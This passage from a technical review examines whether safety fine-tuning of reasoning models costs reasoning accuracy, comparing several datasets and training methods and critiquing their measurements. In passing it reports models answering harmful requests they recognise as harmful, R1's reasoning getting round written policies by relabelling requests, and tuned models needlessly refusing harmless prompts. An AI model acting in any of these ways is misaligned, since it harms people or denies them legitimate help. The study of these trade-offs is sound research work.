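An experiment by Jiang and colleagues makes this more plausible. Without changing any weights, they replaced the traces of several models with one fixed sentence about answering without much thought. For DeepSeek-32B, one of the models that Huang and colleagues tuned, the share of safe responses on StrongREJECT rose from 50.5 to 99.7 percent. Cutting the trace short is therefore enough to increase safety greatly, and DirectRefusal's high safety and low accuracy may both come from shorter thinking. Comparing trace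 lengths on the mathematics problems would test this, but Huang and colleagues report only accuracy.

Refusals could have the same effect on the scores. All 1,000 training examples end in a refusal, and a model trained on them may treat some of GPQA's chemistry and biology questions as dangerous. If s1.1-32B had refused 40 percent of the GPQA questions and answered the rest as well as before, it would have scored 35 percent, its actual score. The model would still be less useful, but the remedy would be different.

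A later repetition suggests that answer format and token limits also matter. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, which shares an author with the original study, tuned s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of epochs. GPQA accuracy fell from 60.1 to 35.4 percent, almost the same drop as in the original study. But the tuned model scored 74.4 percent on MATH-500, compared with 48.8 percent originally. This difference of 128 questions is far too large to be sampling error, so the size of the loss must depend on some detail of training or testing that differed between the two papers.

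The repetition allowed 5,000 tokens for trace and answer together. A limit like this cuts off long traces before they reach an answer, which may be why the untuned model solved only 8 AIME24 problems instead of 12. A model tuned on DirectRefusal has learned to write short traces, so the limit probably lowers its score less and makes the loss from tuning look smaller. Huang and colleagues don't state what limit they used.

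The strangest result in the replication was a drop in accuracy from 94.1 to 58.1 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The tuned model did better on competition problems than on these. A general decline in reasoning would normally affect harder problems first, so refusals, missing traces or answers in the wrong format probably account for part of the drop.

The learning rate and the repeated epochs could also have damaged the model's reasoning, largely for reasons unrelated to safety. Five passes over 1,000 nearly identical responses would probably narrow a model's behaviour whatever the topic. The amount of training does seem to matter, since in a 2026 replication on a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell further as the number of safety examples grew. A useful control would have been to tune the same model, with the same settings, on 1,000 harmless questions with equally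 short and uniform responses. If accuracy fell just as far, the problem would be narrow fine-tuning rather than safety. The definition that Sun and colleagues use attributes the whole drop to safety tuning, but without that control, this is an assumption.

### From one recipe to a general claim

The experiment establishes that fine-tuning a reasoning model on a thousand short refusals and nothing else lowers its accuracy. It compared each model's scores on the same tests before and after tuning. The DirectRefusal losses were far larger than sampling error and appeared in three models. A developer who tunes a model this way should expect a serious loss.

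The experiment by Huang and colleagues doesn't establish that every safety-training recipe reduces reasoning accuracy. They used only supervised fine-tuning and say their findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Their two-stage procedure also simplifies the one it imitates. They note that DeepSeek's description of R1 includes a later stage of reinforcement learning, which was meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. Their own safety stage included no reasoning practice, and adding some might have prevented the loss.

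Others repeated the claim in a broader form. Wang and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that better safety came with greater sacrifices, and cite it alongside older work in which training on human feedback made chat models worse at translation and reading comprehension. The older work makes a trade-off plausible, but it concerns different training and different abilities. Their summary also omits LIMO-32B, which lost accuracy without becoming safer. Ulurmak and Kurban more cautiously conclude that the relationship between capability scores and robust safety is still poorly characterised, and they avoid comparing numbers across papers whose test procedures differ in important ways. Their view implies that any loss should be measured for each training recipe rather than assumed.

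A single recipe that made a model safe without reducing its accuracy would refute the claim that a loss is inevitable. The original SafeChain result does not refute it, because R1-7B still gave unsafe responses to nearly half of the StrongREJECT prompts after tuning.

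## Experiments that change the safety training data

If fine-tuning on a thousand near-identical refusals makes a model much worse at mathematics, one remedy is to write better examples. Several groups have tried this since April 2025, and most report that their models became much safer while reasoning about as well as before. Their methods differ in where the traces come from, what they contain and how the examples are filtered.

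### Traces written by a larger model

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) had R1 reason from written policies. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm, each with its own policy on how to respond. R1 was given each request with the matching policy and wrote a trace and an answer. GPT-4o then graded the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning, and only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. The group cut these to 1,000 by removing examples from the most common sources and categories.

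This strict filter made models safer but barely changed their reasoning accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 1,000 top-graded examples responded safely to 93.3 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 83.9 percent for the same model tuned on lower-graded examples. Average reasoning accuracy was 57.4 and 57.7 percent, respectively.

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used more data and a looser filter. They had R1 write 15,000 traces, 10,000 for plainly harmful requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks, and instructed it to look for clear risks while thinking and refuse if it found any. They discarded only responses that lacked an explicit refusal. They decided against giving R1 written policies because its reasoning sometimes bypassed them, for instance by assigning a request to a less restricted category. They then tuned the smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled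 from R1, so the new traces came from the same model as the original reasoning data. They trained for one pass through the data, at a tenth of the learning rate that Huang and colleagues used.

### A safety check inside the trace

Yong and Bach found that models often recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion and built a dataset to train models to act on what they recognise. Its 1,000 examples, sampled from SafeChain, comprise 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Each trace begins with a sentence, taken from an R1-style trace, that restates the request. GPT-4o supplies the next sentence, which says whether the request is harmful and why. If it is harmful, the trace ends with a fixed sentence saying that no further consideration is necessary. Otherwise, the trace goes on to solve the task. The final answer to a harmful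 request is left blank to save training time.

The group trained with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that works on a compressed copy of the model. They also tested the effect of the three-step structure. Tuning R1-7B on refusals without the structure lowered its average accuracy from 72.6 to 55.8 percent, while tuning with the structure lowered it to 69.8 percent. R1-8B started at 58.1 percent, and its accuracy fell to 54.1 percent without the structure and rose to 58.7 percent with it. How a refusal is written can therefore affect accuracy a good deal, though apparently more for some models than others.

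The same four researchers refined the idea in a method called AltTrain, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). AltTrain keeps the mix of about 900 harmful and 100 harmless examples and nearly the same three steps. Tuning an 8-billion-parameter model takes about an hour on one graphics processor. The researchers report strong safety gains with minimal effect on reasoning. When they left out the opening restatement, the model's reasoning deteriorated noticeably. About 99 percent of R1's traces open with such a restatement, so they think a trace without one is too far from what the model learned to write. Keeping a single sentence of the restatement avoided most of the damage.

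### Deciding before the trace

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) reports that models distilled from R1 resist jailbreaks much better with the trace switched off. Its method, PreSafe, trains a model to decide, before it starts thinking, whether to refuse.

The group first put a set of requests to a safe model, which could be the same model without its trace, and recorded which ones it refused. They trained a small classifier to predict these refusals and used it to give every training request a refusal probability. The training set had about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests. During safety tuning, a temporary extra layer tries to predict the refusal probability from the model's internal state just after it has read the request. The training loss, which is the quantity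 that training reduces, has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{align}}$$

L<sub>task</sub> is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on examples in which the model refuses harmful requests at once and solves harmless ones with a full reasoning trace. L<sub>align</sub> measures the extra layer's prediction error, and λ sets its weight. Reducing that error changes both the layer and the model, so the model learns to separate harmful from harmless requests before writing anything. Developers then remove the layer and the classifier, so the finished model runs no slower than before.

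PreSafe cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 26–67 percent to 3–7 percent across six models. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of the untuned models on AIME24, MATH-500 and GPQA.

Training a model to refuse before thinking is the most direct of the data-based remedies, because a refused request produces no trace in which harmful content could appear. If the model fails to refuse a harmful request at the start, however, it still writes a full trace. The extra training signal may also be essential. When Wang, Tu and colleagues only deleted the traces from STAR-1, the share of safe responses from their tuned 7-billion-parameter model fell from 93.3 to 79.2 percent.

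### Traces the model writes itself

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had each model write its own safety examples instead of using a larger model. They took SafeChain's requests and put an instruction before each harmful one, saying that the prompt was harmful and the model should refuse. The model answered harmless requests as usual. They used Llama Guard to remove unsafe responses, then fine-tuned the model on the remaining responses with LoRA, leaving out the instruction so that the model learned to refuse without being told to.

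The theory behind the method uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. Let p be the model's distribution over responses to a prompt, α the share of these responses that pass the safety filter, and p⁺ the distribution of those that pass. For any other source r of responses that pass,

$$KL(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + KL(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

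The first term is the same for every source. If half of the model's responses pass the filter, it is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The second term is zero only if r equals p⁺, so among all safe training sets, one sampled from the model's own safe responses requires the smallest change. The refusal instruction weakens this result somewhat because it changes which safe responses the model writes. The result also concerns only the distance between the training data and the model, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge does not by itself determine how well the tuned model performs.

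The instruction is necessary because a model rarely refuses the requests it most needs to learn to refuse. SafeChain keeps a request only if all five responses to it are safe. A request that the model handles safely 95 percent of the time is therefore kept with probability 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, while one it handles safely half the time is kept with a probability of only 3 percent. The rule thus selects requests that the model already handles well. When Lee and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B's responses without the instruction, their combined measure of harmful responses and needless refusals rose from 19.6 to 21.3 (lower is better). With the instruction, it fell to 4.5. SafeChain's weak safety results may have a similar cause, although a different model wrote its responses.

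### Accuracy before and after

Four of these groups tuned models distilled from R1. The table gives average reasoning accuracy in percent before and after tuning. The groups used different tests and settings, so accuracies can be compared only within a cell.

| Data | 1.5B | 7B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 44.2 → 43.0 | 60.4 → 57.4 | 56.3 → 55.2 | 70.2 → 68.8 | 74.8 → 76.1 |
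| RealSafe-R1 | 40.8 → 38.8 | 59.5 → 58.5 | 55.4 → 54.6 | 68.0 → 69.1 | 71.0 → 69.9 |
| R1-ACT | 36.1 → 36.3 | 72.6 → 69.5 | 58.1 → 59.8 | 74.4 → 74.6 | not tested |
| ThinkSafe | 53.8 → 57.3 | 69.2 → 69.6 | 67.7 → 67.6 | not tested | not tested |

The largest loss is 3.1 points, and the 17 changes average a loss of about 0.4 points. All four sets of tests include AIME24, where a single problem moves a four-test average by 0.8 points, so most of the individual changes could be due to chance. STAR-1's tests also include MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with about 12,000 questions and a standard error of only about 0.6 points. Scores on it changed by between −1.3 and +1.2 points, with a slight gain on average. This is probably the best evidence in the group that training on good safety data need not reduce accuracy much.

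The RealSafe-R1 row leaves out TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Zhang and colleagues include it in their average, where its gains of 3 to 8 points mask small losses on other benchmarks. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell at all five model sizes, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. Each drop is weak evidence alone, but five in the same direction suggest a small real loss in programming ability.

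The safety gains were mostly large. STAR-1 raised the share of safe responses from between 36 and 68 percent to between 90 and 96 percent, depending on the model. R1-ACT cut compliance with harmful requests from at least 75 percent to between 10 and 17 percent. ThinkSafe helped this family less. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, R1-7B's rate of harmful responses fell from 57 to 40 percent.

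ThinkSafe worked better on the Qwen3 models. Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 38.2 to 9.6 percent, while its average accuracy rose from 74.5 to 77.2 percent. Average accuracy fell from 45.0 to 44.0 percent for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 64.9 to 64.4 for the 1.7-billion one, but rose from 76.1 to 78.4 for the 8-billion one. The 8-billion model's gain probably has little to do with ThinkSafe, because every dataset that Lee and colleagues tried, including DirectRefusal, raised its average. Most of the datasets also raised its GPQA score by 7 to 11 points, so the untuned GPQA score was probably too low for some incidental reason.

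These results show that safety tuning does not always lower reasoning accuracy. R1-ACT made a 14-billion-parameter model refuse most harmful requests with no measurable loss of accuracy, and STAR-1 did the same for a 32-billion-parameter model. However, some of the models refused harmless prompts much more often after tuning, especially the smaller RealSafe-R1 models.

### Rewording outside examples

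*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (February 2026) reports much worse results from safety training. Fine-tuning s1.1-7B on each of DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT steeply reduced its accuracy. The proposed remedy, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), has the model reword the examples before it trains on them.

The model is told to rephrase each trace in its own words, and then to do the same with the answer. DirectRefusal's standard trace, "I should not answer this question!", becomes "For safety, I must not answer this question." One filter catches outputs that pass 5,000 tokens without finishing. Another searches for words such as "rephrase", which suggest that the model commented on the task instead of doing it. If a passage fails either check, the original wording is used, so the reworded datasets may still contain some text the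 model didn't write.

Before tuning, s1.1-7B had an average accuracy of 57.8 percent over GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, and 38.3 percent of its responses to harmful prompts were safe. Afterwards the figures, in percent, were:

| Data | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, reworded | Remaining loss in points | Safe, original wording | Safe, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 9.1 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
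| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 13.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 15.5 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewording recovered 30 points with DirectRefusal and 21 with R1-ACT, with little or no loss of safety. This is strong evidence that wording matters, because the requests, the decisions and the training settings stayed the same. But the model still lost between 9 and 16 points when trained on the reworded data. The larger s1.1-32B shows a similar pattern with DirectRefusal. Its average, which includes AIME24 in place of MMLU-Pro, fell from 68.4 to 47.0 percent with the original wording and to 60.1 percent with the new wording.

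STAR-1 gained only 3.4 points from rewording, perhaps because a model writes differently when it paraphrases a text than when it reasons. In one published example, the original trace starts with "Okay, so the user is asking", while the reworded version reads like a memo, with headings for the safety decision and the response plan. ThinkSafe avoids this problem because the model responds directly to the request instead of paraphrasing a text.

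The DGR paper also reports that very few examples are enough to make the model refuse. Training on ten examples in their original wording raised the share of safe responses from 38.3 percent to 89.3 percent with DirectRefusal, 98.2 percent with STAR-1 and 88.4 percent with R1-ACT. This supports the view of In and colleagues that safety tuning mostly activates knowledge the model already has. It also suggests that much of the training on a thousand examples is unnecessary and may cause avoidable damage. Measuring the reasoning accuracy of the ten-example models was the obvious next step, but the published results cover only their safety and their frequent refusals of harmless prompts.

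### Weak points in the DGR measurements

All the reasoning tests had the 5,000-token limit that cuts off the untuned model's long traces. The untuned model's true accuracy is probably higher than 57.8 percent, so the true losses are probably larger than the table suggests. For comparison, In and colleagues allowed 8,000 tokens on AIME24 and 16,000 on HumanEval.

The MMLU-Pro scores are odd even before safety tuning. The untuned s1.1-7B scored 28.7 percent, half the 57.4 percent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model it was built from. Truncated traces are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because s1.1-7B solved 81.4 percent of MATH-500's competition problems under the same token limit. Some answers were probably marked wrong because of their format. After tuning on R1-ACT, the MMLU-Pro score was 4.3 percent, whereas guessing would have scored about 10 percent because most questions have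 ten options. The tuned model was probably not giving usable answers, so its score is weak evidence about its reasoning.

The chat model's own results also look wrong. It scored 19.2 percent on MATH-500 here but 65.2 percent when Wang, Tu and colleagues tested it.

Leaving out MMLU-Pro is a simple check on how much this matters. The untuned model then averages 67.4 percent. Training on the data with its original wording lowers the average to 20.9 percent for DirectRefusal, 50.6 for STAR-1 and 26.6 for R1-ACT. With the reworded data, the averages are 58.2, 56.3 and 50.1 percent. Rewording therefore still helps when MMLU-Pro is excluded, but losses of 9 to 17 points remain.

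R1-ACT's safety results also seem contradictory, because the tuned model gave safe responses to 98.4 percent of the prompts in three test sets but had a harmful score of 40.0 percent on BeaverTails. The most likely cause is the blank answers in R1-ACT's harmful examples. A model trained on them may leave its own answers blank too. BeaverTails uses a different classifier from the other tests, and that classifier may label a blank answer harmful because the question is harmful. Rewording R1-ACT left the blanks in place and lowered the harmful score only to 39.9 percent, whereas rewording STAR-1 lowered it from 17.1 to 4.8. Another possible explanation is that the model judged some of the fairly mild questions in BeaverTails harmless and answered them. Counting the blank answers would show which explanation is right. Until then, the 40 percent doesn't establish that the model is unsafe. Some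 of the responses counted as safe in the other tests may also be blank, and therefore useless.

### Unfamiliar text or heavy training

The DGR paper attributes the safety tax to distribution shift and supports this with two experiments on DirectRefusal. Both use four measures of textual similarity to compare s1.1-7B's solutions to MATH-500 problems before and after tuning. In one, as the number of original examples grew from 100 to 600, similarity declined and accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent. In the other, which used 600 examples throughout, raising the share of reworded examples from none to all increased similarity on most measures, and accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 percent.

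Both experiments seem to include the same condition, 600 examples in their original wording, but the reported accuracy is 16.4 percent in one and 29.0 percent in the other. If both figures come from the 500 problems in MATH-500, the difference is nearly five standard errors. Either accuracy varies a great deal between training runs or the conditions differed.

A more basic problem is that these measures compare the tuned model's solutions to mathematics problems with the untuned model's, whereas distribution shift is supposed to be a property of the training data. A model that can no longer solve a problem will write a different solution, so lost accuracy could cause the low similarity as easily as the reverse. The DGR paper attributes the low word overlap to models repeating the safety phrases they were trained on. If they did this in response to mathematics problems, part of the "reasoning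 loss" is refusal.

Two experiments by Lee and colleagues test the explanation more directly. In the first, they took two models of similar size but different families, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, and trained each on the data the other had written. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of accuracy after training on R1-Distill-1.5B's data, but only half a point after training on its own. It may have picked up some habits from a weaker reasoner, but that can't explain the whole loss, because its accuracy fell to around 42 percent, while R1-Distill-1.5B scores 54 percent.

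The second measured the perplexity of the training data, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 1.55 on the model's own traces and 7.35 on STAR-1's, so STAR-1's were much less familiar to it. Its average accuracy was still almost the same before tuning on STAR-1 (64.9 percent) and afterwards (65.0 percent), which suggests that unfamiliar text is not enough on its own to damage reasoning.

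The same datasets also produced very different losses in different studies:

| Data | Largest loss in another study | Loss for s1.1-7B in the DGR experiments |
|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 3.0 points (Wang, Tu and colleagues) | 17.1 points |
| R1-ACT | 3.1 points (In and colleagues) | 36.7 points |
| DirectRefusal | 4.7 points (Lee and colleagues) | 39.3 points |

The wording was the same, so unfamiliar wording alone cannot explain these differences. The models, tests and training differed. The DGR paper used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and updated all the weights in its main experiments. Wang, Tu and colleagues also updated all the weights, but at a fifth of that rate, and the other two groups used forms of LoRA.

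One of the DGR experiments trained s1.1-7B more gently on reworded DirectRefusal data, using QLoRA and the lower learning rate. The model reached 98.7 percent safe responses and an average accuracy of 59.2 percent, slightly above the untuned model's 57.8 percent. A matching run with the original wording should have shown whether rewording still helps under gentle training, but its results are hard to believe. Its scores on five of the eight benchmarks, including all three that measure safe responses, match the untuned model's to the first decimal place. Ten examples were enough to change those scores drastically in the main experiments, so either this run had almost no effect on the model or some of the untuned scores were copied into the wrong row.

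Unfamiliar text therefore seems to do damage mainly when training is heavy, and almost any reasonable wording may cause little harm when training is lighter. Testing this properly would require training one model on the same examples in both wordings, at several learning rates, with and without LoRA.

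## Mathematical analysis and limits on weight changes

The results so far don't explain why safety tuning sometimes reduces accuracy. Learning to refuse harmful requests may unavoidably make a model reason worse. Or the loss may be a side effect of how training changes the weights, in which case developers could keep the same training examples and restrict the weight changes. Several groups have tried such restrictions, most of them starting from the same short calculation.

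### When a safety step harms reasoning

Training works by reducing a loss. The gradient of a loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, so a training step moves the weights the opposite way. Let g<sub>s</sub> be the gradient of the safety loss and g<sub>r</sub> the gradient of the reasoning loss. A safety step of size h moves the weights from θ to θ − hg<sub>s</sub>. If h is small, the reasoning loss L<sub>r</sub> changes by

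$$L_r(\theta - h g_s) - L_r(\theta) \approx -h\,(g_s \cdot g_r)$$

The dot product g<sub>s</sub> · g<sub>r</sub> multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If it is positive, the safety step also improves reasoning. If it is zero, the step leaves reasoning unchanged, to a first approximation. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the step makes reasoning worse. Sun and colleagues derive the same expression for SAVeR², which trains on safety and reasoning examples together. There it gives how much the safety part worsens reasoning compared with training on the reasoning examples alone.

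Gradient projection removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient and leaves the rest:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

A model with only two weights might have the safety gradient g<sub>s</sub> = (1, −2) and the reasoning gradient g<sub>r</sub> = (1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so a safety step of size 0.1 raises the reasoning loss by about 0.1. The squared length of g<sub>r</sub> is 2, so the corrected gradient is (1, −2) + ½(1, 1) = (1.5, −1.5), which has a dot product of zero with g<sub>r</sub>. The corrected gradient's squared length is 4.5, compared with 5 for the original, so the safety loss falls 90 percent as fast, by about 0.45 per step instead of 0.5.

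Projection keeps less of the safety improvement when the gradients conflict more directly. It keeps 25 percent at an angle of 150 degrees and nothing when the gradients are exactly opposed. In that case no small step could improve safety without harming reasoning, as would be true of an unavoidable trade-off. Exact opposition seems unlikely in a model with billions of weights. Strong conflict is more plausible where the two kinds of examples resemble each other, as with dangerous and ordinary chemistry questions.

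### The SAVeR² bound

The calculation covers one small step, and the errors in the approximation add up over many steps. Sun and colleagues prove a limit on the total:

$$\text{safety tax} \le \frac{L}{2}\sum_t h_t^2\,\|\tilde{g}_{s,t} + \beta g_{r,t}\|^2$$

Here t counts the training steps, β is the weight given to the reasoning examples, and L limits how quickly the gradient of the reasoning loss can change as the weights move. The bound depends on the square of the step size, so halving every step and taking twice as many halves the bound while covering about the same distance.

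The proof assumes that the reasoning loss is smooth, so that L exists. The steps must also be small enough for the bound to be informative. Sun and colleagues give no estimate of L, so a developer can't use the bound to calculate how many points of accuracy are at risk. Finally, g<sub>r</sub> has to represent the abilities the developer wants to keep. A gradient computed from mathematics problems doesn't protect programming ability, except where mathematics and programming depend on the same weights.

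The published algorithm makes this last assumption less likely to hold. To preserve more of the safety gradient, it draws a pool of reasoning examples and computes g<sub>r</sub> only from those that conflict least with safety. The proof doesn't model this selection. Suppose that (1, 1) in the example above is the average of two problems with gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2). The safety gradient (1, −2) helps with the first problem and harms the second. If the algorithm keeps only the first, it finds no conflict and makes no correction, so the average reasoning loss rises as much as it would without projection.

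The proof also assumes that the weights move exactly along the corrected gradient. Adam-family optimizers, one of which Sun and colleagues used in a short warm-up stage, rescale each entry of the gradient separately, so they can change its direction. For example, doubling the second entry of (1.5, −1.5) gives (1.5, −3), which conflicts with (1, 1) again.

Sun and colleagues tested the projection by training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. On MATH-500, the model scored 90.60 percent without projection and 93.06 percent with it, compared with 92.80 percent before any safety tuning. The gap of about 2.5 points between training with and without projection is roughly 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance. On LiveCodeBench, the model scored 32.53 percent without projection and 33.73 percent with it, a difference of two problems out of 166.

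The untuned model scored 39.76 percent, solving ten more of those problems than the final model. Eight of the ten had already been lost by the end of the warm-up, which was ordinary fine-tuning on 100 safety examples with no projection. This drop could also be due to chance, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method eliminates the loss in reasoning performance from safety training.

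Safety also seems to have improved with projection, as the model's combined score on the BSA benchmark was 78.01 with it and 68.66 without it. Removing part of a safety gradient shouldn't make a model safer, so other differences between the two training runs probably contributed, and they may also explain the gain on MATH-500. Leaving out the reasoning examples also gave 90.60 on MATH-500, and a lower LiveCodeBench score of 30.13. Training on reasoning examples may therefore matter at least as much as projection.

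### Protecting several abilities at once

An average gradient can hide a loss. The corrected gradient (1.5, −1.5) leaves the average of the two problems unchanged, but only because it improves one of them by as much as it worsens the other. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, avoid this with a method called orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), which protects each ability separately. It computes one gradient for each of several small reference datasets. Together these gradients span a subspace, the set of all directions that one can build by combining them. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace, the corrected safety gradient is

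$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - U U^{\top} g_s$$

Unlike the SAVeR² formula, OGPSA removes the shared part of the gradient even when it helps reasoning. With g<sub>s</sub> = (2, −1) and g<sub>r</sub> = (1, 1), the safety step would have improved reasoning, so SAVeR² leaves it unchanged. OGPSA reduces it to (1.5, −1.5), which removes the improvement.

The main experiments used two chat models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so they test the principle but not its effect on long reasoning traces. The training data were 10,000 safety examples, and the reference data covered helpfulness and truthfulness. One setting used supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The table gives Qwen's scores in that setting as percentages, with higher scores being better. StrongREJECT is the safety test.

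| Test | Before | Ordinary training | OGPSA | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 29.4 |
| GPQA | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 21.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 64.8 |

OGPSA almost completely prevented the 12-point loss in instruction following. It helped little on GPQA, the test in the table closest to reasoning, and the MMLU score was slightly lower than with ordinary training.

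Sun, Zhang and colleagues also report that the average gain over ten tests rose from 33.98 to 42.74 percent with OGPSA. The table of scores shows that this is an average of relative changes, so a test with a very low starting score has a large effect on the average. SimpleQA, where accuracy differed by 2.5 points, accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement. The researchers advise readers to look at the individual tests.

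Further DPO runs on Qwen support the point about representative data. Reference data on truthfulness alone restored SimpleQA accuracy to 3.17 percent, close to the original 3.33, while data on helpfulness alone left it at 1.94. A developer who wants to preserve mathematical reasoning would probably need to include mathematics in the reference data. In these runs, 100 to 200 examples per ability were enough. OGPSA's extra gradients lengthened supervised fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, although mixing in 10,000 general examples took over four hours.

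### Low-rank changes

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, restrict the form of the weight change and need no reasoning data. They repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment with the DirectRefusal examples on three models distilled from R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each model with both full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and LoRA. They kept the original learning rate but ran LoRA for ten epochs instead of five.

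LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

where A has r rows, B has r columns and α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r limits the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mostly used the minimum, r = 1, and applied it only to the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately.

Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but less accurate, as it had for Huang and colleagues. With LoRA, the models became about as safe on StrongREJECT and BeaverTails but stayed close to their original accuracy on AIME24, GPQA and two programming benchmarks. The 14-billion-parameter model became slightly less accurate in programming, as did the 8-billion model on AIME24, while the 7-billion model improved slightly. These measurements are more reliable than most in this literature because each accuracy figure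 averages eight responses per question and the limit of 32,768 tokens left room for long traces. However, the results appear mainly as plots.

Because the examples were the same, this is the best evidence so far that much of the loss from DirectRefusal comes from how training changes the weights. It also fits the small losses that Lee and colleagues found when using LoRA on the same data.

The form of a rank-1 change may explain why it does so little damage. For an input x, the layer's output changes by a multiple of B(Ax). Since A has only one row, Ax is a single number that measures how strongly x points in one direction. If that number is high for harmful requests and near zero for mathematics problems, the update changes how the layer processes harmful requests and has little effect on mathematics. Earlier research had found that a few such directions largely control whether a model refuses.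 Full fine-tuning is much less selective. In the 14-billion-parameter model, it changed most layers in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, as measured by stable rank.

Refusals could also explain part of the difference. A popular programming test starts the model's response with a sentence announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence because it led the fully fine-tuned models to write code when they would otherwise often have refused. These models had therefore kept some of the programming ability they seemed to have lost, and LoRA may help partly by keeping refusals from spreading to harmless questions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the same sentence explains the untuned models' low programming scores in the original SafeChain study.

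They also tried to identify which parts of the weight change mattered. Rank 1 did as well as higher ranks, or better. In the 14-billion-parameter model, changing one type of matrix in 16 of the 48 layers was often enough, if they were the middle layers. LoRA's changes overlapped less with the original weights than those of full fine-tuning, though sometimes only slightly. If overlap caused the damage, removing more of it should help further, but doing so brought only modest and inconsistent gains.

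A simplified mathematical model, based on linear regression, predicts when LoRA should work. If the rank is higher than the new task needs, the damage to existing abilities is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\text{excess rank}}{\text{dimension of the existing ability}}$$

An ability that depends on 300 independent directions would lose about a tenth as much as one that depends on 30. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple, like refusing, and the ability it needs to protect is complex, like reasoning. Consistent with this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA lost its advantage when they tuned a chat model and measured how well it followed instructions. The OGPSA experiments also fit the prediction, since LoRA lowered Qwen's IFEval score to 29.4 percent, compared with 51.9 percent after ordinary training. However, LoRA did better than ordinary training on Llama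 when DPO was the only stage, so the prediction doesn't hold in every case.

The study covers only safety data made up of short refusals to plainly harmful questions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks, which they think need other defences. A rank-1 change may be enough to teach a model to refuse, but the study doesn't establish that it is enough to teach safe reasoning about ambiguous requests.

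Developers could also identify the weights that reasoning depends on and freeze them during safety tuning. This would work best if safety and reasoning used mostly separate parts of the network. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) located neurons critical to reasoning, switched them off, and concluded that current safety training doesn't depend on deep reasoning. The evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The safety task was so easy that the probes scored nearly 100 percent in every layer even before the neurons were switched off. Probes can also detect only whether a model still represents a request as harmful, not whether it would still refuse it. The experiment didn't test whether safety tuning with those neurons frozen would preserve reasoning.

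### The curvature objection

These methods all rely on knowing which directions to avoid, and those directions can change as the weights change. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this defeats protections based on a fixed subspace. They study the opposite problem of protecting a model's safety, which it can lose during later training on harmless material such as mathematics.

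Suppose that a model has two weights, x and y, that safety depends only on y, and that the new training loss is x + xy. At the starting point (0, 0) the gradient is (1, 0), so the first step doesn't change y. With a step size of 0.1, x moves to −0.1. The gradient there is (1, −0.1), because the loss surface is curved, so the next step also changes y, and therefore safety. After one, two, three and four steps, y is 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06.

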